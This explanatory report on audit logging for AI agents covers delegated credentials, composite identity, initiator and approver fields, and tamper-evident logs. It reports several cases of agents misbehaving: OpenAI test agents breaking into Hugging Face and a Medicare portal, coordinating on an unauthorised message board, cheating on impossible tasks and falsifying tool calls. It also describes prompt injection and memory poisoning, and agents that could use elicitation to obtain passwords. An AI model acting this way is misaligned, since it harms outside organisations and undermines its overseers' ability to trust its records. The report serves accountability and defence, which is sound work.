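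The harness should therefore take the name from Maria's sign-in and write it into the record itself, and the model should have no way to change it. Arcjet, which sells security software for agents, gives similar advice in *Producing Compliance Evidence for AI Agent Activity*. It tells developers to limit the extra details attached to each decision to values that the server controls, such as authenticated user identifiers, and never to include free text from users.

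Authentication can't distinguish a user from an agent that has the user's password. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a feature called elicitation that lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that an agent could use it to request a password and then impersonate the user. The tool's log would then record the agent's sign-in as the user's.

### Three credential designs

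A company can give an agent access to a tool in three ways, which put different names in the tool's log.

| Credential | Names in the tool's log | What an investigator can't tell from that log |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own | Maria Ortiz | Whether Maria or the agent acted |
| The agent's own account | Support agent 14 | Who gave the instruction |
| A delegated credential | Maria Ortiz and support agent 14 | Neither of these is missing, if the tool records both names |

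*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes impersonation from delegation. It extends OAuth, a widely used standard that lets one application use another on a person's behalf. If an agent impersonates Maria, a server that receives the agent's token can't distinguish the agent from her. If she delegates to the agent, the agent keeps its own identity and the server can identify it as acting for her.

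An agent can impersonate Maria without her password. An authorization server, which issues OAuth tokens, can give the agent a token in her name that works with only one service and expires after a few minutes. This is much safer than sharing a password, but the mail server's log still shows only Maria.

An agent with its own service account may be able to do things that its user, Maria, can't. If the account can open payroll records, she could ask the agent to read them to her. Surapani and colleagues discuss this as the "confused deputy" problem, in which an intermediary uses authority that the person making the request may not have. The payroll system would record the access as permitted, because the service account had permission.

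The account is still a reasonable choice if the harness checks Maria's own permissions and sends the request number to the tool. Each agent should have a separate account. GitLab warns its developers that if several features share an account, that account may appear to have both written and reviewed the same code change.

A delegated credential puts both the user's and the agent's names in the tool's own record, so the investigator doesn't have to rely on the harness's log. This is especially useful when another company runs the tool and can't search the harness's log.

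### Token exchange

Under RFC 8693, the harness can obtain a delegated credential for Maria's email as follows:

1. The harness starts with two tokens. The subject token represents Maria, and the actor token represents the agent.
2. It sends both to the authorization server and asks for a token that works only on the mail server and only for sending email.
3. The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether the agent may act for Maria. Her token can include a "may_act" field that identifies who is allowed to do so.
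4. The authorization server issues a new token that contains both identities.
5. The harness presents the new token to the mail server, which can use both names in its decision and its log.

The contents of the new token might look like this. All the values are invented.

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://mail.example.com",
  "exp": 1772546820,
  "scope": "send_email",
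  "sub": "maria.ortiz@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "support-agent-14"
  }
}
```

The "iss" field identifies the server that issued the token, and "aud" identifies the server that should accept it. The token expires at 14:07 UTC on 3 March 2026, the time in "exp", and "scope" limits it to sending email. The "sub" field identifies the subject, Maria, and "act" identifies the actor, her agent.

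The actor token is optional. If the harness sends only Maria's token, delegation is impossible and the new token identifies only her. Even if the harness sends both tokens, the authorization server may issue a token that does not include both identities. A company should inspect the tokens it receives before relying on them for its audit log.

The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old and new tokens. If the company cancelled Maria's original token at 14:03, the agent's token might keep working until 14:07 unless the company had built a way to pass the cancellation on. A short token lifetime limits how long an agent can keep acting in the name of someone whose access has ended.

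The log should record the identities from the token but not the token itself. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them, and NIST notes that people often leave them unprotected in logs. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on how to avoid exposing tokens to attackers.

### Delegation chains

Suppose the support agent hands the task of sending the email to a separate mail agent. Another exchange can produce a token that contains both agents:

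```json
{
  "sub": "maria.ortiz@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "mail-agent-3",
    "act": {
      "sub": "support-agent-14"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is making the current call, and the most deeply nested actor is the earliest. An investigator can read the chain from the inside out to see that Maria instructed the support agent, which handed the task to the mail agent.

Jones and colleagues require a server to base access decisions only on the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are included for information only. An auditor needs that information, but the mail server would still accept the call if the support agent were missing from the chain, and the company might not notice the gap until an investigation.

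*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating a chain of actors over several token exchanges. The draft proposes six sets of rules, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose. A company that built its log from tokens that list only some of the actors could therefore miss an agent even if everything worked as designed.

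Another ambiguity is that systems use "sub" for people, service accounts, agents and other software, so a name such as "support-14" could be any of these. McGuinness's draft adds a field for the type of each party. In its example, an employee called Alice asks an agent to book a business trip. She remains the subject as the request passes from her employer to a booking company and then to that company's internal systems, while the current actor changes from the agent to the booking tool.

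### GitLab's composite identity

GitLab's "composite identity" combines a person and a service account in a single token. The agent can use a resource only if both have access to it (GitLab, 2025). If only one of them can read a confidential issue, the agent can't read it for the user.

When a user and their agent have different roles, the more restrictive one applies. GitLab's customer page, *Composite identity*, gives the example of a user with the Maintainer role whose agent has the Developer role, so the agent works as a Developer. However, the agent can reach every project that both it and the user can access, including projects where the user has never used it.

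GitLab's *Composite Identity*, a separate guide for developers, explains that the token belongs to the service account and includes the person's ID number in its scope, for example as "user:123". The sample token above does the reverse, with Maria as the subject and the agent as the actor. A company that combines both kinds of record has to decide which name goes in which column.

In the audit event, the service account is the author and the person appears in separate fields. An event from an agent working for Maria might contain these invented values:

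| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| author_id | 9014, the service account |
| author_name | Support agent on behalf of @mortiz |
| human_author_id | 123 |
| human_author_name | Maria Ortiz |
| human_author_username | mortiz |

GitLab cuts off "author_name" at 255 characters. Maria's username comes at the end, so it could be lost if the service account name is very long. Searching by "human_author_id" avoids this.

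Searching by that field alone would still miss some of the agents' work for Maria. If a session runs on her own token, GitLab records her as the author and leaves out the "human_author" fields. An investigator has to search for her number in both the author and "human_author" fields.

The same piece of work can also have different authors in different parts of GitLab, such as the commit (a saved change to code) and the merge request (a proposal to add changes to a project).

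| Record | Maria's role | Service account's role |
|---|---|---|
| Audit event | Named in separate fields | Author |
| Merge request | Author | None as author |
| Commit pushed by the agent through Git | Committer | Author |

Maria is the author of the merge request because many companies forbid people from approving their own code. If the service account were the author, she could ask an agent to write a change and then approve it herself. For compliance purposes, GitLab treats prompting an AI system to write code as equivalent to writing it. This is a good reason for the exception, but the exception means a count of "author" across all three records would mix people with agents.

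GitLab has had trouble attributing agents' work consistently. GitLab's fault report *Duo Agent Platform* describes an activity feed that showed the person as the author of an agent's commits, even though the software had set a different name on them. GitLab is also changing how it attributes notes written by agents, so that the person becomes the author when two experimental settings are on. Anyone comparing old and new records needs to know which rules were in force.

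GitLab advises customers to check three kinds of evidence to find out whether a service account accessed a project. Membership shows that the account could enter the project, a session shows that an agent ran and for whom, and access records show what it requested. One type of access record covers only requests through one of GitLab's interfaces and excludes Git operations, so an agent could copy all of a project's code without creating a record of that type. The session's job log would still show the copy.

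### Anthropic's and Docker's user fields

Anthropic's Cowork and Docker's governance feature take the person's name from the account signed in on the computer.

| Product | Field | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cowork with Anthropic accounts | user.email | The user's Anthropic account |
| Cowork on third-party deployments | enduser.id | The signed-in user's identity |
| Cowork on all deployments | process.owner | The login name on the computer |
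| Docker | username and user_email | The signed-in Docker account |

A company that uses both kinds of Cowork deployment can't find everyone by searching for "user.email", because third-party deployments have no Anthropic account to take it from. "process.owner" is always present, but Anthropic defines it as the operating system's login name, so two people who share a login would have the same value.

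Docker records the agent in an "agent" field only when it can identify the agent. A record without that field still contains the signed-in user's name, so a reader could mistake the agent's action for the person's. GitLab's events list the service account as the author, so a reader who checks only that field could miss the person who initiated the action. A combined log should have one column for the initiator and another for the account or agent that acted.

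Anthropic's and Docker's fields don't change what an outside tool records. If Cowork sends an email through a shared account, the company's Cowork log may contain Maria's address while the mail server's log contains only the shared account.

### The initiator, approver, owner and rule author

A record may need to identify up to four people. The table shows their roles in Maria's request, with invented names for the owner and the rule author.

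| Role | Question | Maria's request |
|---|---|---|
| Initiator | Whose instruction started it? | Maria Ortiz |
| Approver | Who allowed an action that needed permission? | Nobody, because no approval was requested |
| Owner | Who is responsible for the agent? | Daniel Osei, support systems |
| Rule author | Who wrote the rule that applied? | Priya Nair, security |

The harness should write the initiator and any approver into the records of the request. The owner and rule author rarely change, so the company can keep the owner in a dated register of agents and the rule author in a dated history of configuration changes. An investigator can then use the agent's number and configuration version to find the right names.

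The initiator and approver of an action are often the same person, because agents usually ask the user for permission. The log should still record both roles. If a payment needs a second person's approval, "initiator Maria, approver Maria" shows a violation that wouldn't be visible in a single "user" field. Docker's approval records have fields for the signed-in user but none specifically for the approver. If a manager approved an action on Maria's computer while she was signed in, the record would probably contain Maria's name.

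Docker identifies the rule and policy behind a decision, but finding out who wrote the rule requires another record. That record may need to name two people. In Arcjet's product, for example, a second person must approve a policy change before it takes effect.

### Runs that nobody started

A scheduled run has no initiator. As with approvals, the field should be marked "none" instead of left blank. The record should also include what started the run, as in this invented example.

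| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Initiator | None: scheduled run |
| Trigger | Schedule 12, weekdays at 06:00 |
| Schedule created by | Maria Ortiz, 9 February 2026 |
| Schedule last changed by | Priya Nair, 20 February 2026 |
| Account used | Service account of the reporting agent |
| Owner at the time | Daniel Osei |

Putting Daniel in the initiator field would make it look as if he gave an instruction at 06:00. Maria set up the run, but Priya may have changed what it does, so the record needs both names.

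An incoming message can also start a run. If an agent answers every email to the support address, the harness should record the customer's message as the trigger but leave the customer out of the initiator field. The sender's address may be false, and the customer has no authority to direct the company's agent.

When an agent runs without a user, it can also lose a limit on what it may do. GitLab's scheduled automations run without a composite identity. Only the service account's role restricts them, because there is no user's access to check as well.

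### When an owner leaves

Arcjet requires each AI system's owner to be a current member of the customer's team. When an owner leaves, Arcjet lists the system as having no owner. This is better than still listing someone who can no longer answer questions, but the customer has to appoint a replacement.

A change of owner should apply only from the date it happens. If Daniel leaves in June and Priya takes over, the March records should still lead to Daniel, who was the owner at the time. The company should keep enough of his account record to resolve old identifiers, and it should never give his identifier to another employee. Email addresses are risky identifiers because a company may later reassign them.

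When an employee leaves, agents that use their credentials may stop because the company closes the account, or may keep running in the employee's name with a long-lived key. Before the employee leaves, the company should find these agents and any scheduled jobs and move each to its own account, with a new owner.

### Standards for agent identity

RFC 8693 is a proposed standard that has completed the IETF's approval process, but the two drafts on actor types and verifiable chains have not completed it. Internet-Drafts expire after at most six months unless their authors renew them, and the April version of McGuinness's draft expires on 1 November 2026.

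McGuinness's draft would also fill a gap in a related IETF proposal, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant. That proposal lets a company's sign-in server confirm a user's identity to another organisation's server. It allows an actor token but leaves the rules for the resulting "act" field to later work.

In the United States, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is working on how companies can apply existing standards to agents. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked how to link an agent's actions to a person's authorisation, and received more than 600 responses.

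In October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the ten tenets say each agent should have its own identity, separate from its users but traceable to whoever launched it. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet.

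The NCCoE plans to demonstrate working systems and publish a practical guide. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still has the status "Soliciting Comments". *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November talk, also describes the demonstration project as planned.

The February paper limited the initial work to agents inside organisations and left out external agents from untrusted sources. The October tenets also cover consumer uses, where identification is harder. If a customer gives their own agent a password, the company receiving the agent's calls may be unable to tell it from the customer.

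## What naming the user achieves, and what it cannot show

The log records that Maria Ortiz started request R-2071, so her employer knows whom to ask about the blocked email. Her name alone doesn't show whether she wanted the email to go to a personal address or knew the agent had tried to send it there.

### The case for recording a name

The log can show what Maria typed and what the agent did next, but only she can explain what she meant. She might say that the customer had phoned and asked for the summary at a personal address, and an investigator could then look for a record of the call. Ojewale and colleagues consider being able to question identifiable people part of accountability. They argue from principle and don't measure whether naming people improves investigations. An interview also depends on Maria's memory, and she may have made 29 other requests that day.

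A name also lets the company count blocks and other interventions by person. With the 200 employees and 1% error rate from the earlier example, each employee gets about two wrong headlines a day. If the errors are independent, someone should reach ten in a day by chance only about once in 280 working days. An employee with ten is therefore worth investigating, because they may be testing the limits or someone may have stolen their account. But someone who handles foreign accounts all day could trigger the same faulty rule every time, so the investigator should first check whether one guardrail produced most of the ten. This benefit is supported by a calculation, which a company would have to test on its own log.

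If someone has stolen Maria's account, the company can close it without stopping the other 199 employees. An incident in July 2026 gives some practical evidence for keeping credentials separate. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI says in its technical report that many of its test runs had shared one credential, which it removed from new runs in early July. Revoking a shared credential cuts off every run that uses it. Closing one account may still not be enough, since OpenAI's staff later had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

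Naming the employee who used the agent is more useful to the company than to the people the agent harmed. The name can help staff find other customers affected by the same mistake. People seeking redress need to know whom to approach, but a customer whose bank details leaked will usually complain to the company rather than to the employee.

Employees who know that the log contains their names may also write more careful instructions, but this is the least certain of the benefits. Some might instead avoid using the agent for difficult cases, or paste customers' data into a personal AI account that the company can't see. A company could test this by introducing named logs in some teams before others, then comparing the number of violations and how much work people moved elsewhere.

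### When the agent made the choice

Maria asked the agent to email a summary but gave no address, so she didn't choose the personal one. She also didn't tell the agent to try again after the block. Attaching her name to either decision can seem unfair.

She might not even have noticed a problem. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test of workplace tasks in which agents often produced a correct result but also took an unauthorized action. A user who looked only at the finished work would have had no reason to complain.

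Recording Maria as the initiator is still accurate, because it means only that she gave the instruction. Her responsibility depends on what she asked for and what she could have foreseen. She would be more responsible for a risky attempt if she had written "get this to the customer any way you can" instead of the ordinary instruction she gave. An investigator can tell these cases apart only if the log includes the instruction as well as her name.

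### When an attacker's instruction runs under someone else's name

Prompt injection makes the problem worse, because the agent may be following a stranger's instructions. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which an agent built on a leading model of the time followed injected instructions in about a quarter of cases. Newer models may do better or worse, but the log would look the same whenever an attack succeeded. If a note in the customer's record had caused the first email, the log would still name Maria as the initiator, even though the agent had obeyed someone else.

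An attacker may act long before the user whose message triggers the attack. If several users' agents share a memory, an attacker with access to it can plant an entry that an agent retrieves only when a user's message contains a certain phrase. According to Shah and Kathrotia, the planted entry can leave the agent's accuracy on ordinary requests unchanged. An innocent employee could later type the phrase and appear to have started the attack.

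Removing the employee's name would not identify the attacker, and it would make it harder to find the original message and warn the employee that someone had misused their session. It protects the employee better to record the source of every piece of text the model received and to examine those sources before accusing anyone. The investigator can then search for other requests in which an agent read the same note or memory entry. If several unrelated employees' agents behaved the same way after reading it, the text is a much more likely explanation than a plan among the employees.

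### When someone approves hundreds of prompts

An approver's name is probably stronger evidence of responsibility only if the person read the proposed action before agreeing to it. Suppose Maria's agent asks for permission 300 times in an eight-hour day, or once every 96 seconds. Spending 30 seconds on each request would take her two and a half hours. If she spends four seconds on each, she finishes in 20 minutes but probably reads very little.

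The user's name shows who had the opportunity to stop the action. To judge whether that opportunity was realistic, an investigator needs to know what the prompt displayed, how long she took to answer and how many prompts she had already answered that day. If she approved a 900-word email after two seconds, the record is good evidence that she didn't read it. The company should then ask why it designed a job that required so many approvals.

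Ojewale and colleagues describe a similar problem in an invented clinic, where an AI assistant drafts notes on patients' visits and doctors are responsible for checking them. Staff later find that some patients' follow-up care was late. To investigate, they need to know how often doctors accepted the assistant's suggestions with few changes.

That figure would be hard to interpret on its own. Doctors might accept 99% of drafts because the drafts are excellent or because nobody reads them. The clinic could find out by giving doctors practice drafts with known errors and counting how many they catch. A company could test its approvers the same way, using proposed actions that the software can't carry out. If most approvers accept the bad ones, adding another approver's name to the log will do little to prevent harm.

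### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a related danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the person closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, even if they had little control over the system. This protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it.

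One of Elish's cases is the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after the aircraft's speed readings became unreliable, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand. The pilots made serious errors, but years of relying on automation had left them with little practice for such a situation. Elish argues that accounts focusing on the pilots can hide how the design of the whole system contributed. Her cases explain how this kind of blame can arise, but not how common it is.

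The same thing could happen to an agent's user. Developers often write rules for an agent in a text file that the model reads. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which 84–96% of the security rules in such files had no matching control in the harness. A company might write "never send customer data to personal addresses" without adding a guardrail. If the agent broke this rule, the company could point to the written rule and to Maria's name, although she had no way to make the agent obey.

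Leaving the user's name out of the log would do little to protect her. Her colleagues might already know that she handled the customer, and they could blame her without any record of what she had asked the agent to do. The log is fairer to her if investigators can also use it to trace the agent's owner and the rule's author, and to see whether the harness enforced that rule. They should check all of this before deciding that she was careless.

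### The initiator and the cause

Maria's sign-in can establish who started the request, but not why the agent tried the personal address. Nian and colleagues point out that research on delegation deals with who had permission to act, while tracing an outcome back through several agents to whoever caused it remains largely unsolved. If several agents contributed to a result, the investigator has to reconstruct a network of their interactions rather than follow a single chain.

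Early attempts to automate this work performed poorly. Shah and Kathrotia report that on Who&When, a collection of logs from failed runs in which several agents worked together, the best of three initial methods identified the step responsible in only 14.2% of cases. On another collection, called TRAIL, models able to read very long texts were also poor at locating errors that people had marked.

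These results describe early methods, so they are now mainly of historical interest. In Shah and Kathrotia's own test, full records made it possible to locate nearly all the planted faults. That test isn't directly comparable because it used different runs, but it suggests that better records help when there is a known fault to find. A real incident may have several causes, and investigators may disagree about which matters most.

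An agent's memory can carry a mistake into a later request. Suppose a manager tells the agent that it may use a customer's personal address once, for one letter. Software that tidies the agent's memory then shortens this to "use the customer's personal address". Months later, Maria asks for an account summary and the agent follows the shortened note. She is the initiator, but the mistake happened when the software dropped the limit. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which this kind of error occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each memory with the authority it carried eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

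One way to check a suspected cause is to rerun the request with and without it. The company could replay Maria's request 20 times with the customer's notes and 20 times without them, in a copy of the system that can't send real email. If the agent tried to email the personal address 15 times with the notes and never without them, the notes would be a very likely cause. A single replay would be weaker evidence, because a model can respond differently to the same text.

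Even this test can miss an influence that isn't in the request. A server that runs a language model may keep calculations from earlier text to avoid repeating them. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of cases in which an agent had abandoned a step but the server had kept the calculations from it. In 25 of 63 cases, those calculations changed a later decision, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the stored calculations fixed every failure. A replay on a fresh server would therefore appear normal, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that the original request was different.

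### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, whose instructions restricted them to a particular way of solving each task. An initiator field in the log could have identified the test or the employee who launched it, but neither the employee nor the test's instructions had called for an attack on another company.

OpenAI's report gives the following sequence of events, all in 2026.

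| Date | What people learned | How they learned it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders linked suspicious internal activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that it didn't need to stop | An alert from a security tool |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken control of an internal service that supplied software to agents | A monitoring alert after the service failed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident | Its own investigation |
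| 19 July | OpenAI's staff found unexpected behaviour by agents, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face | Another alert from the security tool |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible | A comparison of the two companies' findings |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), one of the report's main findings is that OpenAI was unaware of the attack. The companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents when they found that the agents had held credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face's investigation also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had part of the evidence, so they would still have had to compare their records even if either set had named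 a person.

OpenAI then invited researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

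The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run. To check how complete the transcripts were, they took 100 random messages and looked for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts showed far more than the shared credential could have, because they distinguished one run from another.

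Yet the transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI recovered for 20 tool calls. About 7% of the transcripts also contained tool calls that the agents had falsified, which raises the separate problem of whether a log is true.

The records still showed a good deal about who influenced whom. During its active periods, one agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and other agents often passed its assignments on. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had at some point received work that originated with that agent. It was an important coordinator, but not the only cause. The test's creators estimate that about 30–40% of its target programs can't be beaten in the way the instructions require, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways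 to cheat. One OpenAI researcher told them that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, which could explain why they accepted each other's assignments.

Wijk and colleagues could not settle how training had produced the behaviour, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question, along with the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in more depth, examining what drove the agents and how training and deployment contributed. Such an investigation would need records of how the company built and trained the model as well as records of the run.

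Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers used AI agents to analyse most of them, and some of those agents made mistakes. One wrote a misleading account of an agent that had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. Another AI agent, which the researchers asked to review the case, suggested that the behaviour was less worrying because other agents on the message board had approved it, but those agents had no authority to approve anything. A log should therefore record whether an approver was a person or an agent, and whether they had the authority to approve the action.

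Some people made decisions that mattered, including the on-call staff who advised on 27 June that the test could continue. OpenAI's report refers to them by role. It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand the significance of the message board. Internal investigators need to know who gave the advice and what those staff had seen. But if OpenAI had published only the name of an on-call employee, that person could have become the kind of scapegoat Elish describes.

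### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public spending on medical care, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

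According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on *Guardian* reporting, the agent didn't use a private account or password. The portal's operator, Services Australia, therefore had no sign-in to link to a person. OpenAI was better placed to identify the agent because it had records of its own tests, but it didn't learn of the access until August, when it reviewed earlier incidents after the Hugging Face break-in. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* gives 10 September as the date OpenAI notified the government, 84 days after the access.

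The notice went by email to a public inbox, and Bot Mutiny reports that staff read it the next day. Services Australia informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, on 15 September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* reports that the prime minister's office did not hear until the weekend before he announced the incident. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for more details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny.

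Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the access "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. A user's name would not have shortened that delay, because OpenAI already knew that its own agent was responsible. It needed a rule about whom to tell and how soon.

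The hearing also shows that people can demand answers without knowing who launched an agent. Kwon hadn't instructed the agent to enter the portal, but he could explain OpenAI's decisions and apologise for them. The Australian government is still considering whether the access broke the law. For people outside a company, a representative with the authority to answer may be more useful than the name of the employee who started the run.

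OpenAI has since begun monitoring its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this enabled the company to warn the state of New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours. That is an encouraging improvement on 84 days, but OpenAI had also changed its policy to notify those affected before it fully understands an incident, which may have sped up the warning as much as the alarm did.

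Searching old records is much slower and more expensive. OpenAI is reviewing tests dating back to November 2025, and Information Age reports that the material totals about 50 petabytes. The company says the work uses around 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than US$500,000 a day. It has informed over 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar access to Australian government websites. That is reassuring to the extent that the transcripts were complete and the search could detect such access.

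## Whether the log is complete and true

A log can be wrong, as the falsified tool calls in the Hugging Face transcripts showed. The table gives three ways this can happen.

| Failure | How it could affect Maria Ortiz's request |
|---|---|
| Someone alters a record later | An administrator changes the recipient rule's outcome from "block" to "allow" |
| The harness never writes a record | A bug makes the harness skip blocked calls, so the first email leaves no trace |
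| The harness writes a false record | The harness records the address on file as the recipient, although the email went to the personal address |

Append-only storage, hash chains and signatures protect a log only against changes made after a record is written. To find a missing or false record, an investigator needs something to compare the log with.

### Append-only storage and hash chains

Append-only storage lets software add records but not change or delete them. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether outsiders can check agents' records, sets up such a log in an ordinary database. The account that writes to the log can only insert records, and the database rejects attempts to edit or delete them. However, the database's owner could remove these restrictions. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) points to two controls in NIST's catalogue, one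 on protecting audit information from unauthorised changes and one on dividing duties between people. A company that applied both would not let the support agent's administrators also run its log.

A hash chain doesn't prevent a change, but it can make one visible. Each record includes the hash of the record before it, and the software calculates the new record's hash from its contents and that earlier hash:

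hₙ = H(record n, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the hash of record n. The table shows three records from Maria's request, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Record | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 | Personal-data check: redact | 3f8a | b21c |
| 120 | Recipient rule: block | b21c | 90de |
| 121 | Call 2: no email sent | 90de | 57a4 |

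Suppose an administrator changes "block" to "allow" in record 120. The new contents produce a different hash, say c6f3, but record 121 still contains the old one, 90de. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch.

The administrator could hide the change by recalculating the hashes of records 120 and 121 as well. The chain would then be consistent but end in a different hash from 57a4. Only someone who had kept 57a4 elsewhere could detect the change. A company that wants protection from its own administrators therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to someone they don't control.

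The last record is a weak point because no later record contains its hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested this by editing a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A plain hash chain exposed every edit except the one to the last record. The test evidently assumed an attacker who doesn't recalculate the later hashes, since recalculating them would have hidden all ten edits.

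A company could also keep two versions of its log and show one to a customer and the other to a regulator. Each version would pass its own checks. To expose this, Bindschaedler and colleagues publish a hash on a public blockchain at regular intervals. Their software hashes a group of 100 events in pairs, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash, called a Merkle root, represents the whole group. It combines the root with the hash it published for the previous group and publishes the result. An outsider can then use seven other hashes to confirm that an event belongs to the group, without seeing the other 99 events.

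Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a hash chain and write-once storage are enough for a company's internal audits. They recommend a public blockchain for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral party to hold the hashes.

### Signatures and the user field

Software calculates a digital signature from a record and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An administrator without the secret key could recalculate every hash in the log but couldn't sign the altered records. The harness shouldn't hold the key, because an attacker who took over its computer would get the key too. A separate signing service is safer, provided it never signs two different records with the same number.

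A signature or hash protects only the fields it covers. In the log that Dai and colleagues built, the hashes leave out the time of each event, so someone with permission to edit the database could change a time without breaking the chain. Dai and colleagues note that this would be easy to fix.

The signature on each record should cover the user's identifier together with the agent, time, action and previous hash. If the signature on record 118 covered the tool and the recipient but not the user, an administrator could replace Maria's name with Tom's and the signature would still be valid.

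Even then, it shows only that the signing service received a record with Maria's name in it. For approvals, Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a signature or token that links the approver to the specific action. For example, if a manager's own device signed a payment's amount and recipient, the harness could not invent the approval or reuse it for a different payment.

The software also has to put the fields in a fixed order and format before hashing them. Otherwise, two copies of the same record could have different hashes and cause a false alarm about tampering.

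The integrity scale that Nian and colleagues use has four levels.

| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with write access can change a record unnoticed |
| 1 | Append-only | Someone who can lift the restriction can rewrite the log |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Someone who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate the chain |
| 3 | Signed | Someone with the secret key can sign false records |

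A record can be missing or false at any level. The system that Nian and colleagues tested reaches level 3, but its records identify only the session and the software that carried out an action. They don't name everyone in the chain of delegation, and signing a record doesn't add names that the harness left out.

### What the protection costs

Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which includes sending each tool call to a checking service, classifying it and applying the policy. Of the 1,000 calls they timed, 5% had a delay longer than 14.7 milliseconds and 1% had a delay longer than 23.1 milliseconds.

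Bindschaedler and colleagues timed the recording alone and found a median of about 48 microseconds (0.048 milliseconds) per event. Plain logging took 20 microseconds in the same test, so their system added about 27, although they describe the full 48 as added time. About one event in 100 took around 30 milliseconds because it completed a group and the software had to sign the result. Each event took up 512 bytes, compared with 272 for plain logging.

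The 200 employees in the earlier example produce 78,000 records a day. At these rates, recording them would take about half a minute of computing time and 40 megabytes of storage a day. Publishing the hashes would cost about $5,400 a day on Ethereum's main network, but about $1.80 on a low-cost blockchain network, based on Bindschaedler and colleagues' estimate of $2.30 per 100,000 events. Cost is therefore a weak reason to leave a log unprotected, although these figures are rough because blockchain fees vary and most of the test events were synthetic.

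### False records with valid hashes

Dai and colleagues tested whether a hash chain detects false records written by the harness itself. They added a hash chain to the records of aider, an open-source coding agent, and made the harness write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In the other 14 it added a paragraph claiming that the agent had rerun all the tests and they had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

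They also had a language model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks, most of them for coding, and required it to quote the code behind each verdict. It found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log, one of them with a checksum, but the framework itself writes the log. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework that passed. The study left out Claude Code because its source code isn't public, so the result may not apply to commercial products.

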